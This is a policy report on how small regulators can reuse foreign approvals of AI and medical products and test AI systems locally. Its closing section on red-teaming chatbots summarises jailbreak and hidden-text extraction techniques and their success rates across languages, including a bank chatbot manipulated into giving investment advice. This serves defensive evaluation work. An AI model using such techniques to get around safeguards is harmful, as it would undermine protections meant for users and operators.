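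The East African figures compare the joint procedure with its own earlier performance, so they do not show whether it is faster than national review. Zimbabwe's gain is more convincing. By 2019 the country had already cut its median time for new active substances to 473 days, and the two HIV products took about a third of that. But there were only two of them, and the regulator had good reason to hurry because they were urgent.

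The Caribbean figures show how fragile a very small office can be. Its only full-time post was vacant from December 2017 until March 2018. Applications then waited a median of 48 days before anyone began to assess them, up from 14.5 the year before. The office also received more products that WHO had not already assessed, which took longer to verify. Times returned to their 2017 level in the second half of 2018. Liberti and colleagues call the system effective and efficient, but one of them worked at the office, and they had no data on whether member states acted on its recommendations.

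Evidence from medicines regulation suggests that many countries do not adopt regional assessments or are slow to act on them. *Comparison of the Latin America Regulation Landscape and International Reference Health Authorities* reported in 2023 that only Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago had adopted the Caribbean system. In East Africa, countries took a median of seven months to register a product after a joint recommendation, against a target of three. Of the 235 products that went through ZaZiBoNa's joint assessment, countries had registered 152. A government that joins such a scheme should therefore give its officials a deadline for acting on the result.

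Some schemes may work faster because regulators can see the full assessment report. In its collaborative registration procedure, WHO shares its own assessment reports with national regulators. According to WHO slides from late 2025, 38 diagnostic tests registered this way took an average of 71 days, within the 90-day target.

These studies provide much less evidence about safety. A regulator can cut its review time by reading less, and the approval times would not show whether more unsafe products got through. But all nine regulators in the ZaZiBoNa survey said training under the scheme had improved their assessors' work. For a country with few qualified assessors, that improvement may matter more than saving a few months on approvals.

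#### One audit for several regulators

In the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system. Private organisations conduct these audits, and the regulators observe three audits by each organisation before approving it. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) reports the results of a 2014–2016 trial, which the programme evaluated itself.

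In a random sample of 108 audit reports, 88% met the programme's reporting requirements. Four of the regulators then read another sample of 61 to see whether they could base decisions on them. All four found only 36 (59%) good enough, against a target of more than 80%. The regulators had also planned to measure how often they reached the same conclusion from a report, but dropped this because each applied different legal criteria. The pilot did not measure whether approvals became faster.

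A report can therefore follow the agreed format and still lack information a particular regulator needs. The programme responded by revising its template and adding instructions on technical files and sterile devices. Before a supplier commissions an assessment, a small AI regulator can similarly give foreign assessors a one-page list of what their reports must contain.

Countries outside the five can use these audits too. Affiliate members get access to the reports, and non-members can unilaterally accept the audits in place of a local inspection (Bouchra, 2026). This saves a small regulator a trip to a factory or software company abroad, but the audit is only a procedural check.

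### How regulators treat AI medical devices

Regulators that already rely on foreign approvals have begun to extend the practice to AI, South Africa most directly. SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) requires suppliers of higher-risk AI devices to show an earlier approval from Australia, Brazil, Canada, the EU, Japan, the United States or WHO's programme. Software that directly influences clinical decisions and could seriously harm patients if it is wrong will usually count as higher-risk.

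Even when a foreign regulator has approved a device, SAHPRA, South Africa's health products regulator, wants evidence that a device trained on foreign data performs equally well on local patients, and it may impose further conditions. But its power to examine each device is still developing, because it does not yet register devices individually. Companies list them when they apply for a licence to import or manufacture.

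The rule could also hurt the developers who know local conditions best. As written, a company in Durban that builds a triage tool for Zulu-speaking patients would need approval from one of those foreign authorities or WHO, even if it never planned to sell abroad. IMDRF recommends that reliance be voluntary and not the only route to approval. A small regulator could follow that advice by reserving the few full reviews it can carry out for local products that no foreign authority has a reason to assess.

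Singapore and Malaysia rely on each other's medical device registrations to shorten their own reviews. HSA's *Regulatory Reliance* describes the programme, which the two countries piloted from September 2025 to February 2026 and then continued. Malaysia expects to review a device registered in Singapore in 30 working days instead of 60, and Singapore offers reviews up to 30% shorter in return. These are promised times, and HSA gives no results from the pilot. The programme covers medical devices in general, but it excludes those that the two countries classify differently and requires the intended use to be the same in both.

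Large regulators, such as Britain's, also rely on foreign certificates and approvals. About 90% of the medical devices in use in Great Britain carry the European CE mark, according to Sidley's *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (2026), and in early 2026 the government consulted on recognising such devices indefinitely. It also plans a route for products approved in Australia, Canada or the United States. In the MHRA's *Response to international reliance, UKCA marking and in vitro diagnostic devices consultation* (2025), the government decided to admit software that American authorities had cleared on the basis of similarity to an existing product, but only if the software is entirely equivalent to that product biologically, technically and clinically.

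Some respondents to the British consultation wanted extra scrutiny for software that contains AI, while others found the equivalence test already too strict. The draft rules would let the regulator attach its own conditions or require monitoring after release, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. These powers matter for AI because a tool judged equivalent to an approved product can still make different mistakes in a British hospital.

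### How acceptance has failed

#### The Gambia's syrups

In 2022, about 70 children in The Gambia died of kidney failure after taking cough and cold syrups from an Indian manufacturer. WHO's laboratory tests found toxic industrial solvents in the syrups. The manufacturer had an Indian licence to make the syrups for export, and they were not sold in India. India's health ministry said that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them, but The Gambia had no laboratory that could do so.

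Each country therefore relied on the other to check the syrups. A Gambian inquiry also found that the importer had not registered them with the national regulator, so import controls failed too. In 2023 India began to require tests of cough syrups before export, and The Gambia required tests of Indian medicines before shipment.

AI suppliers could also export systems that nobody has assessed at home. The EU AI Act covers systems that companies sell or put to use in the EU, or whose output people use there. A European company could therefore build a triage tool solely for export and not assess it under the Act. A regulator that relies on a European assessment should ask whether the supplier sells the same version in Europe.

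#### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants before French authorities stopped sales in 2010. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system since 1997. TÜV's auditors announced their visits, and the company hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. The auditors examined procedures and files but did not test the implants.

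TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act if they saw signs of a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires surprise audits of device manufacturers at least once every five years, with tests of product samples.

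Every country that accepted the CE mark had also accepted this certificate. A dishonest AI supplier could deceive assessors more easily, by giving them a carefully prepared version of its tool and selling hospitals a cheaper one. An assessor can check for this by using the tool through a hospital's ordinary account and comparing its answers with those in the supplier's report.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

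Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, and some of the agency's specialists did not know how powerful the software had become during development. Most other authorities based their approvals on the American one and looked closely only at selected features.

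Many countries had approved the aircraft, but few had examined it independently. Suppose each of five authorities has a 70% chance of finding a fault if it examines the aircraft itself. If all five do so independently, the chance that they all miss the fault is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If four of them copy the fifth, the chance is 30%.

IMDRF suggests that regulators deciding whether to trust an authority consider how many others rely on it. This is a reasonable sign of reputation, but when many regulators rely on the same authority, they all become more vulnerable to its mistakes. Countries in a region could reduce this risk by each examining a different part of a widely used AI system and sharing what they find.

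A regulator can withdraw its acceptance of an aircraft even if it can't certify one itself. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and many other countries did so before the United States. An AI regulator needs the same legal power to suspend a foreign-approved system because of local incidents.

### The end of Swiss recognition

Recognition can also end for political reasons, even when nothing is wrong with the products or their assessors. Switzerland and the EU had recognised each other's assessments of medical devices since 2002. On 26 May 2021, new EU device rules came into force and the two sides needed to update the agreement. The EU had linked the update to a wider treaty on their relations, and Switzerland ended the treaty talks that same day. Without the update, Swiss manufacturers immediately became foreign suppliers, who needed a representative in the EU and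 new labels. The Swiss industry association, which was campaigning for a solution, estimated that this would cost 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year.

Switzerland continued to accept European certificates unilaterally, so its hospitals could still buy European devices. But foreign manufacturers now had to appoint a Swiss representative, and the Swiss regulator lost access to the EU's shared system for supervising devices. In 2022, parliament told the government to accept American approvals too, which would make the country less dependent on one partner.

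Unilateral recognition is safer for an importing country than it looks, because a partner cannot cancel it. But the partner can stop sharing the reports and warnings that make it useful. A law on AI can prepare for this by naming more than one acceptable source of assessments and letting existing approvals continue for a fixed period, such as a year, if an agreement lapses.

### Why AI approvals are harder to reuse

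A sample of a medicine can show what is in the rest of its batch, but a supplier may update its AI model every week, so an approval from March may describe a version that no hospital still uses in April. WHO recommends using foreign assessments for later changes as well as for the first approval, which also keeps the versions in different countries consistent. This is essential for AI because most of the versions that patients encounter will be later ones.

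Some device regulators now approve certain changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test each one, and may then release them without a new application. Singapore lets companies make pre-approved software changes under their own quality systems and monitors the results. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, was still waiting for international guidance in September 2025.

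A regulator that relies on an American approval has to decide whether to accept such a plan too. Doing so means accepting future versions that no authority will examine before release. If the regulator accepts only the original version, local hospitals may miss security fixes, and the supplier may refuse to maintain an old version for a small market. A workable compromise is to accept security fixes automatically but require notice and a fixed set of local tests for any change that could alter the tool's advice.

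Foreign findings about AI are probably also less likely to hold locally than foreign findings about medicines. A drug can work differently in patients with other illnesses. Unlike a drug, an AI tool may also depend on the language patients speak and the abbreviations their nurses use. But software tests can be much easier to repeat. The Gambia needed a chemical laboratory to check its syrups, while a regulator can send the same 300 patient cases to a triage tool every month from an ordinary computer.

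The greatest difference from medicines at present is that there are few AI assessments to accept. Medicines regulators can choose among authorities with decades of experience, and WHO evaluates those authorities and publishes lists. AI has no comparable group outside medical devices and a few other regulated products. A ministry could pass a generous rule for recognising foreign assessments of hiring or credit-scoring software and find that no foreign body has issued anything it could recognise.

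### Foreign AI assessments in law

No general AI law appears to automatically recognise another country's assessment of a high-risk system. The EU AI Act comes closest by allowing assessment bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. These bodies would assess systems against the EU's rules, so the provision allows the use of foreign assessors without recognising foreign rules.

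Vietnam has not ruled out accepting foreign certificates. Its AI law lets "recognised" bodies carry out mandatory certification, and its decree accepts equivalent foreign technical documentation, but accepting a document does not mean accepting an assessor's conclusion. Product Compliance Institute's *Vietnam* describes a separate draft circular on recognising conformity assessment results in general. The draft provides for agreements between governments, and for mutual or unilateral recognition agreements between Vietnamese and foreign assessment bodies.

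If this approach applies to AI, a Vietnamese body could accept a foreign laboratory's tests of a treatment robot and add its own checks. This might help the country meet its 2027 deadlines. But most of Vietnam's mandatory certification applies to software that distributes benefits under the country's ethnic policies, and a foreign laboratory is unlikely to have tested such software.

The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to accept the results of other members' conformity assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. Members may first discuss the competence of the foreign assessment bodies, and the agreement treats accreditation under international standards as an indication of competence.

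In 2024 the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted voluntary guidelines to help regulators choose assessment procedures that fit the risk. It had earlier listed ways to accept foreign results, including mutual recognition agreements, voluntary arrangements between assessment bodies, accreditation and unilateral recognition. Because some of these don't require a treaty, a small country can start by accepting results from a single laboratory or for one type of test.

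A regulator's rejection of a foreign assessment is easier to defend if the regulator can say what is missing. For example, a supplier told that the assessment included no patients under 12 and no tests in the national language can respond with evidence. A list of accepted countries drawn up for diplomatic reasons is harder to defend, because WTO rules prohibit members from discriminating between suppliers from different member countries in comparable situations. The regulator should publish its criteria and let any foreign assessment body apply to meet them.

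## Testing whether a system works for the local population

A foreign assessment measures how a system performed with the people, records, equipment and working procedures in that test. A report on the triage tool may not include an error rate for notes that nurses write half in English and half in Swahili, or for a clinic whose only blood-pressure monitor is broken.

Different equipment can be enough to make a system perform poorly. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* cites a commercial system that screens cell samples for signs of cervical cancer. Its maker said that it correctly cleared at least 63.5% of healthy samples, but in an independent test it cleared only 12% and wrongly flagged the rest. Differences in how the testers prepared, stained and scanned their samples probably explain part of the gap.

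Differences between patients can also affect how well a system works. South African clinicians and Dutch engineers developed CAD4Kids to find pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. It found 76% of cases at one large hospital, but according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, its performance varied between groups, including by exposure to HIV.

Some systems work well far from where their developers trained them. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* reviews software that looks for diabetic eye disease, with studies from India, Thailand, Zambia, Brazil and Rwanda. The software generally performed well even where infrastructure was weak, especially when clinics took images in a standard way. Most of the studies were small and short, but they are a reason not to assume a foreign system will fail.

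Often there is no local study. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* found that 30% of studies tested a system on data from a different place than its training data, and almost none of those tests were in low-income or lower-middle-income countries. *Artificial intelligence for women's reproductive health* reviewed 116 studies and found that about three-quarters lacked such a test, and that systems usually performed worse when researchers did one.

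### Four local checks, cheapest first

A regulator can do these checks in order and stop once it has good reason to reject the system or limit its use.

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the training population with the local one | The supplier's description of its data, and local statistics | Groups and conditions missing from the training data |
| Rerun the system on local past cases | Records with known outcomes, and access to the system | Whether its accuracy holds up locally |
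| Measure errors by group at the threshold in use | Enough cases in each group | Who gets the missed cases and false alarms |
| Watch a trial run | A willing hospital or office, and several weeks | Whether staff can use the output and act on it |

The comparison is mostly desk work. The supplier describes the people in its training data and states exactly which outcome the system predicts. An assessor compares this with local figures on age, language, illness and equipment. If the training data contained no children, the regulator can restrict the triage tool to adults without running any tests.

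For a rerun, assessors enter into the tool what nurses recorded when past patients arrived, then compare its advice with what happened to those patients. The supplier should not receive these cases beforehand, because it could adjust the tool to fit them.

Old records can also make a system look better than it is. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* describes the problem in studies of software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Many of these studies tested the sputum of people without symptoms only if their X-rays looked suspicious. Those who had the disease but a nearly normal X-ray were never recorded as cases, so the studies did not count it as an error when the software missed them.

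The number of urgent cases matters more than the total. If 5% of 2,000 past patients were urgent, the test includes only 100 urgent cases. A tool that catches 90 of these probably has a true detection rate between 83% and 94%. If the 100 patients are split equally among four languages, a tool that catches 22 of one group's 25 could have a true rate for that group from 70% to 96%. Assessors can add extra urgent cases from small groups, but they must then use the real proportion of urgent patients when they estimate how many alarms would be false.

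Most such tools produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, so error rates mean little unless assessors measure them at the threshold local staff will use. The best threshold depends partly on how many false alarms local services can handle. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, WHO recommends that each tuberculosis programme decide what share of cases it wants to find, then set the threshold with local data. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes work of this kind in Tondo, a district of Manila.

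A threshold that suits the average patient can still work poorly for some groups. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that tuberculosis software can miss some patients with HIV, whose disease may show up less clearly on an X-ray. It also raises more false alarms for people who have had tuberculosis before. A software update can change these results, so the threshold may then need resetting.

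A trial can start with the tool producing advice that staff do not see, so that its mistakes harm nobody and assessors can compare its advice with ordinary care. Later, staff see the advice while a supervisor watches how they use it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, rated the output of an early AI assistant for clinicians from 1 to 5. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that advice could get the lowest mark if it suggested a treatment that was wrong for local conditions. Such ratings are useful when no recorded outcome can show whether the tool or the clinician was right.

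A trial can also measure whether patients benefit. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, 51.5% of patients completed their referral after AI-supported eye screening, compared with 39.6% in the other group. The difference was only just statistically significant. Rerunning the system on old images could not have measured this difference.

### The child-welfare model

The government of a Latin American country uses a model to score children every month, so that local offices know which ones may need help. Eticas audited it in 2019 and 2020, using data on 3.9 million children, with 280 variables from sources such as the census, schools and criminal records. The audit report has never been published. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give its main findings without naming the country, so outsiders cannot check them.

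The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates the child from the family, although the government presented the score as a measure of the child's vulnerability. The model could predict this outcome better than the four other possible targets. But it treats many children who suffer serious abuse or neglect as unharmed, because they never enter such a programme. The programme may be full, a judge may decide otherwise, or no official may hear of them.

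The developers also excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information on their parents, from training and testing. The system still scores these children every month, although none of its published performance figures apply to them. An assessor could have found both problems by reading the documentation, before running the model.

#### What an area under the curve of 0.94 left out

The model's headline figure was an area under the curve of 0.94. This means there is a 94% chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who entered the programme than to a randomly chosen child who did not. It measures how well the model ranks children across all possible thresholds.

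The system raises an alert for the 5% of children with the highest scores. It flagged 73% of the children who entered the programme. About 3 in every 1,000 children entered it, which would be 11,700 of the 3.9 million. The next table applies this threshold to the whole population.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the programme | 8,540 | 3,160 | 11,700 |
| Did not enter | 186,460 | 3,701,840 | 3,888,300 |
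| Total | 195,000 | 3,705,000 | 3,900,000 |

Of the 195,000 alerts, 8,540 (4.4%) would concern a child who entered the programme. In practice, only offices in pilot areas received lists, so the real number of alerts was smaller and the percentage may have differed.

An alert is still informative, because a child with one is about 15 times as likely to enter the programme as a child picked at random. That may justify a friendly visit and an offer of help. But an alert is very weak evidence against a family, since more than 95% of alerts would be for children who never enter the programme.

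The headline figure, the area under the curve, did not show this because it compares one child who entered the programme with one who did not, although 332 children stayed out for each one who entered. Strictly, the rarity of cases does not change the figure, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that it inflated it. If 300 in every 1,000 children entered the programme and the model made errors at the same rates, it would correctly flag 219 of the 300 and wrongly flag about 34 others. The area under the curve would be the same, but 87% of alerts would be right.

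The figure can also give false reassurance. A caseworker who hears that the model is "94% accurate" may stop worrying about a child without an alert, although the model missed more than a quarter of the children who entered the programme. A regulator can avoid both mistakes by asking suppliers for the four inner cells of this table, calculated from local data at the threshold in use.

#### Differences between groups

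The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but it still predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for others. Removing the variable mainly made this difference harder to monitor. The model also labelled children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as it did foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so the records probably contain less about them.

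These ratios compare predictions, so by themselves they do not show that the model is wrong about a group. For example, teenagers received more high-risk labels than small children, but perhaps more of them enter the programme. To check, assessors need to know what happened to the children in each group. The audit therefore recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

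### The Robot Laura audit

Robot Laura warns hospital staff in Brazil when a patient's condition may be getting worse. Eticas audited it for the Inter-American Development Bank (BID in Portuguese). According to BID's *Robô Laura* (2021), the developers trained the general model to predict death in hospital, using data from about 121,000 visits to six hospitals in three states. They retrain it for hospitals with five years of records, and each hospital's medical team chooses its own alert threshold.

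The developers gave the auditors 2,874 patient records from one hospital in southern Brazil. The auditors excluded seven patients under 18 because there were too few to test the system on that age group. The most striking difference was between men and women aged 18 to 39. When the system predicted death, it was right for 67.9% of the men but only 39.3% of the women.

| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Men | Women |
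|---|---|---|
| Patients | 143 | 217 |
| Deaths | 20 (14.0%) | 12 (5.5%) |
| Predicted deaths | 28 | 28 |
| Correct predictions of death | 19 (67.9%) | 11 (39.3%) |
| Missed deaths | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 1 of 12 (8.3%) |
| False alarms among survivors | 9 of 123 (7.3%) | 17 of 205 (8.3%) |

Most of the gap comes from the base rate, as with the child-welfare model. Young women died less often, so a larger share of the system's predictions that they would die were wrong. Even if its error rates had been the same for women as for men, only about 43% of those predictions would have been right.

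BID concludes that the system tends to underestimate the risk for young women, and recommends warning hospital staff. But a low share of correct alarms is a sign of too many alarms, which means overestimating risk. The evidence that the system misses a larger share of women is based on one missed death in each group. If it had missed one more woman, the miss rate for young women would have doubled to 16.7%. Among patients aged 40 to 59, it missed 4 of the 52 women who died and 2 of the 60 men, which also suggests that it misses more women, but this sample is small too. The warning is a reasonable precaution, and the hospital should repeat the test with several years of records.

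The hospital was already using the system, which creates another difficulty. If an alert led a nurse to save a patient, the audit counts that alert as a false alarm because the predicted death never happened. A silent trial avoids this problem.

The audit also could not show whether the alerts helped patients. BID summarises an earlier study by Kalil and colleagues (2018) of 60 patients with infections at a private hospital in Curitiba. After the hospital introduced the system, the average response time fell from 305 to 280 minutes, but the time until patients were prescribed antibiotics did not change significantly.

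### Face and speech recognition in India

Some of the earliest local tests in developing countries examined commercial services in India. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three of them. Jain and Parsheera (2021) tested four face-processing services, Jaiswal and colleagues (2022) tested face recognition, and Mishra and Gorana (2021) tested speech recognition. All three adapted a 2018 American study that compared how accurately commercial software classified faces of different sexes and skin colours. The services did much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western test sets.

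Mishra and Gorana also found that poor labels can distort an audit. If a transcriber mishears a speaker from Tamil Nadu, for example, the test may count the software's correct answer as a mistake. Local assessors should therefore check a sample of the labels before they count errors.

These audits are four or five years old, and the companies have probably updated their services since, but newer studies suggest the problem remains. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) measured how often software wrongly matches photographs of two different people. For one system, the rate for Indian faces was 2.5 times that of the median group, and the rate for White faces was 0.3 times. The highest group's rate was nearly nine times the lowest group's for that system, compared with roughly three times for seven open systems. A police force could therefore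 reduce the gap considerably by choosing a different product.

Earlier collections of faces treated "Indian" as a single group, so *IndicFairFace* (2026) presents a set balanced by state and gender. A regulator in any country should choose the groups that matter locally before it looks at the results, because a national average can hide a region where the software works badly.

Testing face recognition also now requires less labelling by hand. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with roughly labelled photographs, such as web search results, and uses the face-recognition systems themselves to find wrong labels. The researchers tested five cloud services and found lower accuracy for Asian women. But a web search is likely to find more photographs of politicians than of farmers, so a test for a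 national identity system would still need photographs of ordinary citizens, taken with the cameras that officials will use.

### Thirteen light assessments in Africa and Asia

Published audits of systems in use are rare in developing countries, but Eticas and GIZ, Germany's development agency, have tried a lighter method there. They assessed thirteen systems between 2022 and 2026, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, though GIZ counts more than 16 uses of the method. Nine of the thirteen were in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, including systems for landslide warnings, cashew disease detection and finding government services through a chatbot. Three were in India and Indonesia, and one, a farm-advice platform, served both Kenya and India.

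*Responsible AI Assessments* (Martín Zamorano, González Vizuet and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of an assessment. Assessors read the project's documents, hold a short call to choose the main issues, and write down specific guesses about whom the system might serve badly. They then question the developers for up to two hours, ideally together with local experts and future users. The result is a three- to five-page report that recommends changes.

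A small assessment takes about 18 to 20 hours, or about two and a half working days, according to GIZ's *Five FAIR Forward Products for replication* (2026). That is slightly less than the three-day document check in the invented country's reduced rule. The estimate for each step counts a two-hour call as two hours however many people attend, so the total staff time is higher.

The method produced useful findings. In a Ugandan project that estimated coffee harvests from farmers' photographs, the assessors suspected that the data came mainly from regions with advanced farming and from people with smartphones. They also noticed that men dominated the data and that details such as location and farm size could identify individual farmers. The farm-advice platform had worked hard to check its answers, but it had no organised defence against users who try to manipulate the chatbot and no plan for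 AI incidents.

Such problems are easiest to fix early, and most of the systems were still at the data-preparation stage. GIZ's *Lessons Learned* (2026) reports that assessments during development worked much better than those after a system was finished. If developers design a system for large farms, they may be unable to adapt it later for the small farmers who make up most of its users.

Because the assessors examined unfinished systems, they could not measure how often the systems would fail in real use or whom they would harm. Martín Zamorano and colleagues warn that a single assessment gives only a snapshot, does not replace an audit, and cannot guarantee that a system is harmless. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the assessments found significant risks in every system, but they give no figures on how many teams made the recommended changes or whether the changes helped. GIZ supported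 the projects and Eticas sells assessments, so both have an interest in presenting the method as a success.

The method is a good way for a small regulator to compare populations, and it has the advantage that developers have to answer questions in person. It should not lead to a certificate. The teams in these projects were willing to share their data and code, but a company that fears losing a contract may answer much more guardedly.

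### Choosing which systems to test

A regulator can require the comparison of populations for every high-risk system, because the supplier carries out most of it. Reruns and trial runs take more time, so the regulator has to choose where to use them. The main reason to test a system is that its mistakes could cause serious harm, especially if people cannot easily notice or reverse them. The regulator should also consider how far local use differs from the foreign test. The table applies both criteria to four invented systems.

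| System | If it is wrong | Existing evidence | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | Patients may die while they wait | Foreign test with other languages, illnesses and staffing | Rerun with errors by group, then a trial run |
| Software that stops benefits | Families lose income, and few appeal | None | Rerun on past decisions before any use |
| Eye-screening software | Some patients lose their sight | Good studies from two similar countries with the same camera | Small sample of local images |
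| Chatbot that gives office hours | Someone makes a wasted trip | Foreign test in another language | None by the regulator |

The eye-screening software can do more damage than most systems, but the evidence about it is more likely to apply locally, so the regulator can spend less time on it than on the benefits software. When two systems have similar risks, the regulator should usually start with the one that affects more people. For example, it should test a model that already scores millions of children every month before a new product that one clinic wants to try.

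A test is worth running only if the result could change what happens. Before testing, the regulator should write down which results would lead it to reject the system, change the threshold or exclude a group. If a ministry will keep its software whatever the test shows, the assessors' time is better spent elsewhere, unless publishing the result could change the ministry's mind.

What a regulator can test may also depend on its access to the system. Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records for welfare, but could not get access. In Argentina, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires used only the published method to find contaminated training data in a system that predicted teenage pregnancies. A regulator without access can also start with the published method, and can refuse approval until the supplier provides the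 remaining information.

Sometimes nobody has recorded the outcomes a rerun needs. A welfare office may know whose benefits it stopped but not which of those people were entitled to them. The regulator can then have caseworkers review a random sample of past cases without seeing the software's answer. Reviewing 200 cases at half an hour each takes 100 hours. The sample should include people whose payments continued as well as those who lost them, because reviewing only stopped payments can find those that were wrongly stopped but not those that wrongly continued.

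## Red-teaming language models with a small team

Assessors red-team a chatbot by writing their own questions and judging the replies. Some of the questions are hostile, because some users will try to make the chatbot misbehave. Rerunning past cases works for systems that produce a score or a decision assessors can compare with what happened, but a chatbot can answer the same question in thousands of ways, and there is seldom a record of the right answer. Three to five people can red-team one chatbot in about a month if some of them speak its users' languages.

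Suppose a health ministry plans to offer patients a chatbot that answers medical questions in Swahili and English. The supplier built it on a language model developed abroad and has tested the chatbot only in English.

### Why English results are not enough

In 2025, government testing bodies from eight countries and the European Union compared the safeguards of two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (wording prompts to get around a model's safeguards). The participants added more than 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore ran the tests, and the participants graded the replies in languages their staff knew.

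A reply was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, though all stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. Jailbreaking prompts produced the worst results, with only about half of at least one model's replies acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category, so the ministry's choice of model could matter a great deal. On privacy, however, English scored lower than other languages.

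These figures come from a single run with few graders, and both models date from 2024, so they are a poor estimate of how a current chatbot will perform. They are still a good reason to test one in Swahili.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has twice brought together testers from across Asia. In late 2024, 54 experts from nine countries posed as ordinary users and looked for cultural bias in four models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) counts 1,335 biased replies, 69.4% of them in regional languages. That share leaves out the prompts that produced acceptable replies, so it doesn't measure how often the models failed. It also partly reflects which languages the testers knew best.

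In January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries spent three hours trying to extract hidden text from simulated applications, half the time in English and half in a regional language. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026).

| Kind of attempt | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose in wording or dialect | 48% | 59% |
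| Using unusual spelling or characters | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to politeness, custom or authority | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as some other task | 46% | 47% |

Most of the difference came from spelling and characters, and appeals to custom worked less well in regional languages. Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within half an hour, but the same approach did not work in Malay. The ministry therefore can't assume a chatbot that is safe in one local language is safe in another.

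### Choosing the system and its harms

The team should test the whole chatbot, not just its language model. A chatbot at Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, was only supposed to explain staff benefits. Testers tried it in Thai, Thai in Roman letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), one Thai prompt led it to name specific securities in a way that could be taken as investment advice. A test of the underlying model might well have missed this, because naming securities is a fault only in a chatbot that isn't supposed to do it.

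For the health chatbot, a team of four could include an engineer, a nurse and two other people who speak Swahili at home. They might list five or six harms, such as telling someone with signs of a heart attack to wait, recommending a medicine that local pharmacies don't sell, or revealing another patient's details. For each harm, they should write down what counts as a failure and how many failures would delay the launch.

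*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, suggests testing ordinary use, deliberate misuse and attempts to get past filters. A health ministry testing a chatbot for patients should probably devote most of its prompts to ordinary use, since far more patients will ask honest questions than attack the chatbot.

### Permission to test

Some developers forbid outside red-teaming and may suspend a tester's account or take legal action. A regulator may have legal powers over the supplier but not over the foreign company whose model the supplier licenses. The team therefore needs written permission from both companies before testing starts. The permission should cover the accounts, the dates, the kinds of test, who may see the records and the team's right to publish. The supplier should also provide a separate copy of the chatbot that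 contains no real patients' data.

A company's permission to test its model does not make it legal to produce illegal material. Ofcom warns that testers who get a model to produce sexual images of children could commit a crime under British law. Other limits vary by country. In India, for example, it is illegal to identify the victim of a sexual crime or reveal the sex of an unborn child. A lawyer should read the list of harms the team plans to test before anyone writes a prompt.

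The work can also distress the people who do it. One person Ofcom interviewed said reviewers often reach saturation after 20 hours of reading distressing content. The team should share out the worst material, let people opt out and set aside money for counselling.

### Writing prompts that local people would write

Translated prompts can fail to test what the originals were written to test, even though translating an existing English test looks like the cheapest way to start. In the joint test, English names in the middle of translated sentences made some prompts less useful. Canada's team found that machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly switched to Mandarin. The team also judged some prompts about misuse invalid under Canadian law and the customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

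*AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes how Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, produced about 2,000 new Hindi test prompts in two months, half on hate speech and half on sexual crimes. Tattle recruited 24 experts, including journalists, social workers and psychologists, for six online workshops of 60 to 90 minutes. The experts wrote 852 of the prompts in full, and Tattle's staff developed most of the others from stereotypes and sentence templates. If each expert attended three to six workshops, as Tattle asked, together they gave 72 to 216 hours, or 9 to 27 working days.

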